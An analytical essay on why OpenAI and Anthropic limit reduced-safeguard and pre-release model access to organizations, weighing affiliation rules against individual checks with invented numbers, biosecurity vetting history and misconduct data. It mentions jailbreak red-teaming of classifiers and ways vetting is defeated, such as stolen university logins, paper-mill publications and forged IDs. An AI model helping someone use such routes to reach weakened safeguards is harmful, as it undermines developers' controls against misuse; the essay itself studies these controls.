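Individuals can't apply to OpenAI for reduced biology safeguards, because all three of its routes are for organizations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general-purpose models and is for "vetted organizations". GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, is for organizations with Enterprise or Business agreements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, academic labs at US universities can also apply through a separate plan, and buying a subscription doesn't give access. A lab at a British or Kenyan university would apparently need its own agreement.

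The Life Science Research Special Access Program is even narrower and requires a service agreement. Institutions request an application through their account representative. OpenAI considers the intended use and the institution's governance, including its biosafety and security controls. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, which have both medical and harmful uses, but the models still block anything close to weaponization. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

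Many of the conditions make sense only for a group. OpenAI's application form for GPT-Rosalind requires applicants to certify that they give access only to people with an approved need and withdraw it promptly when the need ends. Someone working alone can protect an account but has no staff whose access needs managing. Biosafety controls suit a laboratory that handles pathogens, but they are much less relevant to someone testing, entirely in text, whether a model gives dangerous advice.

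Anthropic's Defense Access would not help that person either, because the Cyber Verification Program keeps Anthropic's biology filters on in every tier. Those filters can also affect researchers outside biology. In a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, the Forethought strategist who found Anthropic's Fable model blocking ordinary document review suspected that false alarms from the biology filters caused some of the blocks.

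### Models before release

Developers seldom take applications for access to unreleased models, so the question of whether an applicant is an individual or an organization rarely comes up. Anthropic's free credit program for alignment researchers excludes non-public and experimental models. Anthropic reserves these for a "very limited number" of partners who test models before launch, and the program's March 2026 help article gives no way to apply to become one. The article also says that Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API. Anthropic's usage policy makes no exception for research on jailbreaking (breaking a model's safeguards). Anthropic directs jailbreaking researchers to a bug bounty or, if they already work closely with an employee, to an internal approval process.

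Government institutes are among the testers with the deepest access. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute attack several versions of the classifiers that guard its models. Both found weaknesses, and Anthropic says their work strengthened its defenses. It has continued to give the two institutes access to its latest systems.

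In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to use its next frontier models before release. They could build new evaluations or create controlled demonstrations of how a model could cause serious harm. The announcement mentioned no affiliation rule and emphasized fresh perspectives from the safety community over credentials, though reviewers may still have preferred applicants with institutions. The program was meant to add to OpenAI's own testing, its network of outside red-teamers, and its work with testing organizations and the two government institutes. Applications closed on January 10, 2025, and the announcement mentions no second round.

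Organizations that test models don't all get the same access. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* noted that OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails for a pre-launch evaluation. Another commenter reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no exemption from Anthropic's limits on using Fable for AI research. One reader pointed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which evaluators should get a version with minimal safeguards. That provision applies to people evaluating a model's risks, so it doesn't help researchers who want to use the strongest model for alignment work.

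Outsiders also find it hard to learn what access others have. A METR employee said that METR usually describes its access in the evaluation report, once the model is public. Some commenters thought testers had good reason to keep quiet about their access, since publicity would attract hackers and lead other groups to demand the same treatment. Others strongly objected to this secrecy, particularly when the model was already on sale. An independent researcher negotiating with a developer therefore often can't point to a precedent.

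### From informal sharing to government review

Commenters recall that outsiders could get GPT-4's base model around 2023 by sending a Slack message, but there is no other evidence for this. One commenter said most outsiders ignored it because it was much less useful than the finished assistant. OpenAI therefore risked less by sharing it than a developer would by sharing a finished model that can find and exploit software flaws.

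In April 2026 the two companies took nearly opposite approaches to models with strong hacking skills, so the shift toward organizations has not been steady. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview within Project Glasswing, a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organizations responsible for critical software also got access. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, OpenAI planned to verify thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, to a limited group of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers.

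Anthropic then widened its program in stages. In June it added 150 organizations to the original 50 or so, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic argued that no developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the newer Mythos 5 was available in the company's security product and that the verification program would grow. The October merger gave individuals their first route to Mythos. Over the same months, OpenAI limited its top access level, which had included some researchers, to organizations. By December the two companies' rules, which had started far apart, were almost the same.

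The US government now helps decide who gets the least restricted access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", which is one reason it sets no deadline for these decisions. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used. In October, Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad. This suggests that officials influence which kinds of organization qualify, as well as individual decisions. Anthropic has not explained what officials check or whether they can veto an applicant.

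There is less evidence of a wider government role. In mid-2026 one commenter on *Model access for third-parties* believed that any access to a frontier developer's non-public models might now need government approval, and called this "extremely new", but no one in the discussion cited a rule. The post itself expected officials to make releases slower and harder, and gave a roughly 10% chance that that summer's models would be the last generation nearly anyone could buy. The outcome in cybersecurity has been milder so far, since an individual who passes Anthropic's checks can use the newest Mythos model.

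Safety researchers have gained less from the expansion than security professionals. When Anthropic enlarged Glasswing in June, it said it would next prioritize groups including infrastructure providers, maintainers of open-source software and "safety testers," a term it didn't define. The October program includes infrastructure operators and names open-source maintainers as eligible for Defense Access, but it has no category for people who test the models themselves. A safety organization can apply for Red Team Access only by presenting itself as a penetration-testing firm or an in-house red team, and independent safety researchers can't apply for it.

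## Why developers ask for an organization

OpenAI and Anthropic say which kinds of access they reserve for organizations, but they only partly explain why. OpenAI says information about a biology applicant's organization and plans helps it tell "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no legitimate scientific need. In *Request Daybreak Access*, its cybersecurity form for companies, OpenAI says asking for identification and a professional purpose reduces misuse, though it doesn't expect to prevent all of it. Neither statement explains why someone who can prove their identity and purpose also needs an organization. The contracts and conditions suggest that an organization serves seven purposes for a developer, several of which an individual could also serve.

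### What can go wrong when outsiders get access

Security is the most obvious reason to be careful. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sorted the dangers of letting outsiders evaluate closed models. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, with support from Google, and consulted 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers. They distinguish seven risks:

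- **Model theft:** someone copies the model, either by stealing its parameters or by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden flaw.
- **Safety bypass:** someone tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards.
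- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material leaks by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals an approved user's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account keeps working after the approved period, and someone exploits it.

They add weaponization, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. For someone who can only send prompts, they rated safety bypass as a high risk and model theft as a medium one. They rated theft as a high risk for someone who can read a model's internals, and permission to change those internals as the most dangerous access overall. The ratings are indicative, based on expert opinion, research and public incidents, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

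Researchers use both free credits and reduced safeguards by prompting the model, which Hurel and colleagues place among the least risky kinds of access. The risk of stolen parameters therefore can't explain OpenAI's affiliation rule on $1,000 of credits. Distillation is a poor explanation too, because any paying customer can attempt it. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through heavy automated use of the ordinary API.

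The main worry with reduced safeguards is weaponization. The ratings don't separately cover models whose developers have loosened the filters, so they don't show how much more dangerous Daybreak Red is than standard access.

Hurel and colleagues also list technical, procedural and contractual controls for weaponization and for six of the seven risks, all but model manipulation. They assign every technical control, such as logins that expire automatically and environments that block data export, to the developer. They assign nearly all the others to the developer and the evaluator jointly, and none to the evaluator alone. Their scope includes independent researchers, and most of the controls don't depend on the researcher having an employer, though some do, such as steps for removing departing staff.

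### The seven jobs

| Job | What the organization supplies | Do developers give this reason? | Can an individual do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Someone other than the user who can notice misuse and punish it | Yes, OpenAI for biology | No |
| Contract | A legal party that can sign, pay damages and answer for its staff | They require it without saying why | Yes, at a cost |
| Security controls | Managed devices, network limits, background checks | Yes, OpenAI for biology | Mostly, at a cost |
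| Ethics and biosafety review | A committee or officer who assesses the research | Partly, OpenAI for biology | Only with an outside reviewer, at a cost |
| Proof that the applicant is real | A registration number, an email domain, a staff page | Yes, OpenAI to prevent fraud | Yes, but checking takes longer |
| Cheap filter | A trait that staff or software can check in seconds | No, this is an inference | Not as cheaply |
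| Protection from blame | A name that the public recognizes | No, this is an inference | Rarely |

#### Supervision needs a second person

OpenAI asks organizations that apply for its biology program to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel, and basic controls against insider threats. These controls could include regular reviews of who has access and a division of duties among people with special privileges. OpenAI also asks for a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program. The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, unauthorized access or a breach of the terms. *Request access*, OpenAI's form for its specialized biology model GPT-Rosalind, lists similar conditions and gives their purpose as responsible use.

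Someone who works alone can't meet these conditions. They have nobody to divide duties with, and a person who intends to misuse a model won't report themselves. In an organization, a colleague who gains nothing from the misuse might notice and report it. This can work in a small organization, but only if the colleague can see what happens in the account.

Organizations also create some of the risk they manage. A company with 75 approved users has 75 logins to protect and 75 people who might misuse the model, whereas a solo researcher's access involves one login and one person.

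Developers do some of the supervision themselves. Anthropic normally keeps the data of users in its Cyber Verification Program, and its staff can review warnings that automated systems raise about those users. Organizations with an exemption can use the program internally without Anthropic keeping their data. An independent bug hunter may therefore get closer supervision from Anthropic than an exempt company does, presumably because Anthropic trusts the company to watch its own staff.

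#### What an individual can do at a cost

Individuals can sign contracts, and developers can sue them. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* defined the customer as "you or the organization" that you represent. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement described the customer as an organization, but required authority to sign for an entity only "if" the customer was signing for one, which seems to leave room for individual customers.

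The harder problem is paying for damage. As of August 2026, OpenAI's terms for companies in its cybersecurity program make the customer responsible for everything done with its approved logins. If a breach of the terms leads a third party to claim money from OpenAI, the customer must cover the damages and legal fees, without the usual limits on its liability. A researcher who lives on a $42,000 grant could agree to the same terms, but a serious claim would bankrupt them and OpenAI would recover almost nothing.

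A large company is useful to OpenAI, then, because it has the money to pay a claim. OpenAI doesn't say that this is why it prefers organizations, and in both biology and cybersecurity it exempts government bodies that can't legally accept the clause. Some public universities may qualify for the exemption. OpenAI evidently accepts the financial risk when it has other reasons to trust the applicant. Hurel and colleagues would instead protect researchers, by including liability waivers or legal safe harbors for good-faith research in their contractual controls.

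An individual can also meet many security requirements by keeping a separate laptop for the work, restricting its network connections and logging in with a hardware key. Anthropic enforces some of its rules through its developer console, which gives a workspace no special access until its settings meet the tier's requirements, including the limits on API keys. Organizations attest that they meet other conditions, such as company-controlled devices and background checks. An individual could make the same statement about a laptop, but a background check is meaningful only if someone else runs it.

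OpenAI has stricter login rules for individuals than for organizations. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, individuals have to enroll in OpenAI's login scheme, while organizations can instead attest that their own login system resists phishing. The scheme turns off passwords and ordinary email recovery, and OpenAI warns that people who lose both their login methods and their recovery keys may never get back into their accounts.

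Ethics and biosafety review is harder to assess because developers say little about it. OpenAI limits its biology program to research that the applicant's institution has authorized and that fits its mission. OpenAI doesn't mention an ethics or biosafety committee in the terms, or say how the institution should decide. An independent researcher would have to find an outside reviewer, or the developer could do the review, as Anthropic does when it checks AI for Science applications for biosecurity risks.

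When an alignment researcher only sends text to a model, a university's committees may have nothing to review. The remaining danger is that the model's answers might help someone cause harm, and the developer probably knows more about that risk than the university does.

#### What is mostly convenient for the developer

OpenAI says it checks applicants and their institutions to prevent fraud in its free credit program. Without these checks, a fake researcher could collect $1,000 of credits under several names. But a passport is better proof of identity than an employer, and OpenAI already checks government IDs in other programs. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals in the cybersecurity program go through a government ID check and the kind of identity check that banks use. The person who submits a company's application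 for that program or for GPT-Rosalind must also show a government ID.

An institutional affiliation is evidence that an applicant does research. Papers, code and a good proposal are evidence too, but a reviewer has to read them, while looking up a registration number or a university address takes seconds. Anthropic asks cybersecurity applicants for evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

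Checking affiliation probably saves a lot of work for a developer with thousands of applications, though neither company says it uses affiliation to reduce the number. Anthropic has handled limited capacity differently in at least one program. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that Anthropic made the program invitation-only so that it could reply to submissions quickly. People could ask for an invitation if they were experienced red teamers or had shown skill at finding jailbreaks. Assessing their experience took more work than checking an email address, but it tested the skill that Anthropic needed.

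Developers may also ask for an organization to protect themselves from blame. This is also an inference, since no company is likely to give it as a reason. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, scientists were warning that models trained on biological data could help people design dangerous pathogens. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher among the first customers. If one of them misused the model, OpenAI could say that it had chosen respected organizations with strong controls. It would be harder for OpenAI to defend giving access to an unknown researcher funded by a grant, even if it had checked them just as thoroughly.

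Vetting researchers doesn't always protect a developer from leaks or criticism. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its parameters, ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and inadequate protections. They cite a letter from US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's failure to restrict access to the model.

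### Three applicants

Suppose three people with the same skills, prompts and laptops want to test whether a model gives dangerous biological advice. One is a university postdoc, one has just registered a company with no other staff, and one has a grant but has not registered a company.

| Job | University postdoc | One-person company | Unregistered grant holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Only in an account that the university manages | None | None |
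| Contract | Only if someone with authority signs for the university | Yes, but probably with few assets | Yes, in their own name |
| Security controls | Depends on the device and account | Whatever the founder sets up | Whatever the researcher sets up |
| Ethics and biosafety review | If the university covers this kind of work | Only from outside | Only from outside |
| Proof that the applicant is real | Staff page, university email, ID | Registration number, ID | ID, past work |
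| Cheap filter | Passes | Passes some checks | Fails |
| Protection from blame | Strong | Weak | Weak |

#### The postdoc

The postdoc's university could do every job on the list, but it does some of them only if it is involved in the account. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require anyone who accepts them for an organization to have legal authority to bind it, which a postdoc rarely has. OpenAI likewise requires the person who signs its biology and cybersecurity forms to have that authority and all internal approvals, so the university has to take part in those programs.

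For ordinary credits, by contrast, OpenAI records the postdoc's institution and checks that it is legitimate, but its published rules don't mention a signature from the university or any security controls. If the postdoc opens the account alone, the university probably isn't a party to the contract. The affiliation then gives the developer little more than a reason to believe that the applicant is a researcher.

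Whether the university supervises the account depends on the product. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and its university version, ChatGPT Edu, may be able to read users' content and activity logs. For the Business version, the same passage lists only the power to add, remove and suspend users. OpenAI says its GPT-Rosalind plan for US university labs is based on Business. The plan has its own eligibility and verification checks, which may add some oversight, but the general terms don't guarantee that a university can see what its lab asks OpenAI's most capable biology model.

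If someone signs up for a consumer Anthropic account with a work email address, Anthropic may link it to the employer's enterprise account, whose administrator may then be able to monitor and control it. A postdoc who uses a personal address avoids this.

Even a university that can read the logs may never open them. An administrator who manages thousands of accounts would probably look only after a complaint, which might have to come from the developer. The university could then discipline the postdoc, whereas the developer can only close the account, keep a record and take legal action.

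#### The company and the grant holder

The one-person company meets more formal requirements than the grant holder but adds almost no protection. It can sign OpenAI's biology terms, which set no minimum size, though OpenAI may still reject it. The founder would then be both the only insider and the person named to watch for insider threats, and reports of misconduct would also go to the founder.

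The company may even be a worse party to a contract than the grant holder. Many countries limit an owner's liability for a company's debts, so a developer with a claim against a new company might recover only what is in the company's bank account. If the grant holder signed in their own name, their personal savings would be at stake. That would give the developer a slightly better chance of getting its money, though the grant holder would probably be unwise to sign.

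Anthropic's conditions for small testing firms partly address this. Requiring a year of registration makes it harder to set up a company just to apply, and requiring two certified testers means at least one other person is involved. Anthropic doesn't explain either condition, so these purposes are inferred. OpenAI's biology terms have no equivalent conditions.

Supervision and security therefore can't justify a rule that accepts the company and rejects the grant holder, because the two don't differ in either. The company does have a registration number and is a legal entity that can sign an agreement. Unlike the company and the grant holder, the postdoc has a job to lose, but that deters misuse only if the university is likely to find out.

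## Does affiliation predict trustworthiness?

Developers who ask for an affiliation use it as an easily checked proxy for the applicant's trustworthiness. Trustworthiness has at least four parts: good intent, competence, secure handling and accountability. An affiliation is much better evidence of some of these than of others.

### Four parts of trustworthiness

Good intent means that the applicant doesn't plan to cause harm and isn't acting for someone who does. Few employers test for it. A university department hires postdocs based on publications and references, and would probably discover bad intentions only by accident. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens does look for warning signs, so a job there is better evidence of good intent. Some affiliations are a reason for concern, and Anthropic's rules reflect this.

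Competence is the skill to do the research and the judgment to recognize a dangerous result. Affiliation is probably most informative about competence, because a hiring committee has usually read the person's work. But the committee judged that work for a particular job. A chemistry lecturer hired through a demanding selection process may know far less about testing a model for deception than an AI safety trainee who is between jobs.

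Secure handling means keeping logins, sensitive outputs and any model files away from other people, which depends on equipment and habits. A security firm that manages its staff's laptops probably does better than a solo researcher, but a postdoc who works on a personal laptop may do no better. Meta's LLaMA model leaked even though only approved researchers had received it.

Accountability means the developer can identify a person after misuse and the person would face consequences. It doesn't require good character, since someone with bad intentions may still behave to protect their career. An employer helps identify and punish the person, but only if someone notices the misuse and tells the employer.

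Different kinds of access require different parts of trustworthiness. For free credits, competence matters most, because anyone can buy the same model and a dishonest applicant gains only money. For reduced safeguards, intent and accountability matter more. For access to a model's internals, secure handling matters, because an honest but careless researcher could do as much damage as a thief.

### A worked example with invented numbers

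To use hypothetical numbers, suppose 10,000 people apply for a version of a model that refuses fewer requests, and 10 of them are malicious. Suppose also that 70% of the honest applicants and 30% of the malicious ones have an affiliation.

A developer that accepts only affiliated people admits 3 malicious applicants and keeps out 7. It also turns away 2,997 honest applicants, or about 428 for every malicious one it stops.

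Affiliation is informative in this example. Of the 3,004 unaffiliated applicants, 0.23% are malicious, compared with 0.04% of the 6,996 affiliated ones. An unaffiliated applicant is therefore about five times as likely to be malicious, but still 99.8% likely to be honest. Supporters of affiliation rules can accurately cite the first figure, and opponents the second.

The two figures differ because very few applicants are malicious (the base rate is low). The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) illustrates the same problem. This report for the US government, on the security of laboratories that work with dangerous germs and poisons, uses an example from an earlier study of lie detectors, in which 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies. A fairly accurate test, set to catch 8 of the spies, also flags 1,598 loyal employees. If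 the examiners adjust it to flag only about 40 loyal employees, 8 of the 10 spies pass.

The hypothetical affiliation rule does worse than the sensitive lie detector because it rejects 2,997 honest people to stop 7 malicious ones. The examiners would also investigate the people who failed their test, while a developer with a strict affiliation rule rejects unaffiliated applicants without investigating them.

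#### Adding an individual check

The developer could instead check each unaffiliated applicant's identity, past work and research plan. If this check passes 90% of honest applicants and 20% of malicious ones, the developer admits 2,697 more honest people and, on average, 1.4 more malicious ones. About 0.05% of the people who pass are malicious, almost the same share as among affiliated people who have not been checked.

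Admitting them is worthwhile if one malicious admission does less than about 1,900 times as much harm as one honest admission does good (2,697 divided by 1.4). For affiliated people who face no check, the limit is about 2,300. A developer that admits every affiliated applicant has therefore already accepted nearly the same risk per person.

The same arithmetic gives the best policy for each level of harm, if checks cost nothing and work equally well on both groups.

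| Harm of one malicious admission, as a multiple of the good from one honest admission | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 54 | Admit everyone |
| About 54 to 290 | Admit all affiliated people, and check the rest |
| About 290 to 1,900 | Check everyone, and ignore affiliation |
| About 1,900 to 10,500 | Admit only affiliated people who pass the check |
| Above about 10,500 | Admit nobody |

A strict affiliation rule is right when misuse would be very harmful, but the developer should still check the applicants who meet it. On these numbers, an affiliation rule with no individual checks is never the best policy if checks are free, but it can be once they cost money. If an honest admission is worth $1,000 and a malicious one does $500,000 of harm, checking unaffiliated applicants is worthwhile as long as each check costs less than about $665. A short review by one member of staff should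 cost less than that, but a developer with thousands of applications and two reviewers may still not have time.

Other assumptions move the limit for admitting unaffiliated people who pass the check.

| Assumption | Honest people added | Malicious people added | Harm at which admitting them stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2,697 | 1.4 | About 1,900 |
| 100 malicious applicants instead of 10 | 2,673 | 14 | About 190 |
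| The check passes 60% of malicious applicants | 2,697 | 4.2 | About 640 |
| Only 5% of malicious applicants have an affiliation | 2,697 | 1.9 | About 1,400 |
| 70% of malicious applicants have an affiliation | 2,697 | 0.6 | About 4,500 |

The number of malicious applicants makes the biggest difference. Making affiliation a much better signal changes the results surprisingly little, because most of the malicious applicants were already unaffiliated in the original version. If honest and malicious people are equally likely to have an affiliation, as in the last row, the rule shrinks the pool without reducing the proportion of malicious applicants.

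#### Where real programs might fall

With free credits, a dishonest applicant costs the developer up to $1,000 and gets access they could have bought. If an honest applicant's research is worth at least what the credits cost, one dishonest applicant does at most about as much harm as one honest applicant does good. Fraud for money is presumably much more common than malice, but that doesn't justify the strict rule. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants are fraudsters, with the same shares affiliated as before. Admitting the unaffiliated people who pass the check would then add 2,160 honest researchers and 280 fraudsters, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

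The harm from giving someone a model with reduced safeguards is harder to estimate. It is the harm a malicious person could do with that model beyond what they could already do with standard access or an open-weight model. In cybersecurity, that might be one costly break-in or many. In biology, the worst case is an epidemic, which could outweigh any plausible number of useful research projects. When the possible harm is that large, neither affiliation nor the hypothetical check is good enough, and the developer needs better checks, close monitoring of users, or filters that stay on for everybody.

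### Insiders at high-security laboratories

The 30% figure for malicious people with an affiliation is a guess. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens offer some evidence on the assumption behind it. They admit only people with a job or another formal tie, and they vet those people more carefully than any AI developer vets a postdoc.

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations, killing five people and sickening 17 others. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court ever tested the evidence. If the investigators were right, the attacker had about as strong an affiliation as a researcher can have, with a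 government employer, a secure laboratory and custody of the spores.

For years, affiliation with the institute did little to help the investigators trace the attacker. They looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects, and by August 2002 their interest in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute until 1999, was public. They cleared him after genetic tests traced the spores to a single flask that Ivins had created and kept, in rooms Hatfill had never been able to enter. After that, affiliation did help, because the investigators could search laboratory notebooks, work computers and emails to rule people out.

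An AI developer can already tie each prompt to an account, both for researchers who work alone and for those with an employer. An employer could add records such as work notes and computer files, but only if the person used the employer's equipment.

After the 2001 attacks, the United States required anyone who works with the most dangerous germs and toxins to pass a federal security check. The National Research Council reports that the government rejected 192 of 31,349 applications, about 0.6%, and reversed 22 of the rejections on appeal. Two expert groups drew different conclusions from this low rate in 2009. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US government advisory body, took it as evidence in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* that laboratories and universities already screen their staff extremely well. That conclusion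 would be a good argument for using affiliation as a proxy for trustworthiness, because it implies that employers have already done the screening that an AI developer would otherwise do.

The National Research Council pointed out that the check might equally be too lax. Nobody knew how many dangerous people had applied, so nobody knew what share of them the check had caught. The Council has the better argument, because if ten of the 31,349 applicants had been dangerous, the government could have approved all ten and still rejected 192 other people.

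The Council also noted that suspects in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening. These cases show that screened insiders can be malicious, but not that insiders are worse than outsiders, since only insiders had access they could abuse. NSABB judged the insider risk uncertain but "likely quite small based on history".

The evidence for individual checks is also weak. NSABB found very little evidence that extra personal assessments like those in nuclear and chemical weapons programs, which include psychological evaluations, lie detectors and credit checks, can identify people who pose a threat. The 80% of malicious applicants stopped by the invented check may therefore be too high. An AI developer's task is easier in one respect, because it mostly needs to confirm that applicants are who they claim to be and do the work they describe, not predict a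 breakdown or a change of loyalty, but a patient attacker with a real research record would still pass.

People can also change after they are vetted. A federal clearance lasts five years, and *Securing biological select agents and toxins*, Science Codex's news summary of the Council's report, mentions how much can happen to a person in that time. A developer that checks an affiliation only once, when someone applies, has the same problem on a smaller scale.

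Many of the people NSABB consulted thought the best defense was a workplace whose leaders pay attention and whose staff hold one another responsible. This view favors affiliation, but only with organizations that know what their researchers are doing with the model.

A screening rule can also make things worse if it leads people to relax other safeguards. The National Research Council cites industrial psychologists who warn that theft may rise when a company introduces an honesty test for job applicants and then switches off its security cameras. Similarly, misuse could rise if a developer monitors an organization's users less closely because the organization has passed its review. In the worked example, the three malicious people with access would then be more dangerous than the seven without it.

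### Misconduct among employed researchers

Unlike the anthrax case, surveys of scientists provide a rate of misconduct. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled seven surveys and found that an average of 1.97% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once, with a confidence interval of 0.86% to 4.45%. Up to 33.7% admitted to other questionable practices. At the 1.97% rate, about 140 of the 6,993 affiliated applicants counted as honest in the worked example would have falsified something during their careers.

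These figures are self-reported, so the true rate is probably higher. Later work supports the milder findings. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in Britain, the United States, Croatia and Austria, and found that many had engaged in questionable practices but few had done so systematically.

Misconduct of this kind is weak evidence of whether someone would use a model to attack a hospital, since a scientist who invents data wants a publication or a promotion. It is more relevant to whether a developer can believe what outsiders report about a model's safety. Affiliated researchers do sometimes misuse access to data or systems, as when a Cambridge University researcher collected the Facebook data that Cambridge Analytica used, but single cases don't show how often this happens. The surveys show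 that an academic post doesn't guarantee integrity, but without a comparison group of scientists who have no institution, they can't show whether those scientists do better or worse.

### Stealing, buying and faking an affiliation

Some people who appear to have an affiliation are using someone else's login. The FBI's *Compromised US Academic Credentials Identified Across Various Public and Dark Web Forums* (2022) warned colleges that criminals were advertising college users' logins for sale. Prices ranged from a few dollars to several thousand, according to Campus Technology's *FBI Alert* (2022), and some sellers posted screenshots to prove that the access worked. HSToday, citing the same notice, reports that more than 36,000 email and password pairs for American academic addresses appeared on a public messaging platform in May 2021, though some may have been duplicates.

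The problem is also growing in Britain, or at least becoming more visible. Jisc, which runs the network connecting British universities and research institutions, searches for its members' stolen logins. It found fewer than 10,000 in June 2025 and 15,000 in June 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Tens of thousands of university account logins found on dark web* (2026). The count for May 2026 was above 25,000. Jisc's customers include some public bodies and charities, so not all of these logins belong to academics, and some of the passwords may no longer work.

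Someone who steals a university email account can pass any check that relies on the address alone. They would have more trouble with a program that also looks at a staff page, a publication list or a passport, but some of these can be bought. "Paper mills" write fake scientific articles for $1,000 to $25,000 each, according to *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025), and a customer could use one to meet a rule that asks for a recent publication. Few people would pay that much to get a free chat subscription, but someone who wanted a model with reduced safeguards might.

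An email rule can fail once enough people have a reason to get around it, as happened at the preprint server arXiv. Until January 2026, a first-time author needed only an email address at a reputable academic or research institution. Then arXiv began to require a personal endorsement from an established author in the same field. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026).

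arXiv didn't stop using institutional addresses altogether. In mathematics, under the rules in *Math Endorsement*, authors can get automatic approval if they have both an institutional address and a paper already on the server. An author with papers but only a private address has to supply an institutional one to qualify. The server thus came to treat the address as too weak to admit a stranger by itself but still worth something next to a record of work.

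Identity documents can be faked too, so developers that replaced affiliation rules with passport checks would have to deal with forged passports instead of forged affiliations. Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026), a security vendor's summary, describes a fraudster who got around identity checks at online services.

### Comparing people with and without an institution

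The most useful evidence would be a comparison of misuse rates among affiliated and unaffiliated users of the same AI model. Developers could make this comparison, since they know which affiliations applicants declared and which accounts they later closed. OpenAI and Anthropic don't cite such a comparison in their program rules.

Academic publishing provides rough, indirect evidence. Editors have long suspected that fake papers tend to come from private email addresses, and two groups have tested this. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* (Wittau and Seifert, 2023) compared 12 proven fakes in one journal with 733 papers presumed honest. Eight of the fakes (67%) and 270 of the presumed honest papers (37%) gave only commercial email addresses, such as Gmail.

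A private address was thus 1.8 times as common among the fakes. In the worked example, a lack of affiliation is 2.3 times as common among malicious applicants as among honest ones, so the invented numbers make affiliation rules look somewhat more useful than this real case does. With only 12 fakes, the real ratio could easily be quite different. Nationality also complicates the comparison, because eleven of the fakes came from China, and honest authors in China, Egypt, India and several other countries often use commercial addresses too. Wittau and Seifert concluded that the sign was too unspecific to be reliable and could discriminate against honest scientists in developing countries. They also noted that private addresses keep working when people change jobs, which gives researchers on short contracts a good reason to prefer them.

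Sabel and colleagues had more success by combining signs. They flagged papers whose corresponding author had both a private email address and a hospital affiliation. This rule caught 85% of 400 known fakes, with a false alarm rate of 1% among papers from 2000 and 8% among papers from 2010. A fuller scoring rule caught 94%, with a false alarm rate of 11.5%. It added points for a private email address, a hospital affiliation, a country with many retracted paper-mill articles, and an institution with few publications, and subtracted a point for an institution with more than 1,000 publications.

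An affiliation therefore counted against an author if it was with a hospital and in the author's favor if it was with a large research university. Hospital doctors in some places need publications for promotion, so their affiliation gives them a motive to buy papers. This is why it makes little sense to ask whether affiliation in general is a good sign.

Sabel and colleagues estimated that 5.8% of biomedical papers in 2023 were fake and that, even with the fuller rule, only about one flag in three was correct. If the rule had the same error rates on a pool where one applicant in a thousand is malicious, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The real false alarm rate could be higher, because the comparison papers were at least 13 years older than the 2023 papers and honest authors' habits may have changed. Wittau and Seifert's 37% suggests that it might be, at least for the email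 part.

### What the proxy can and can't stop

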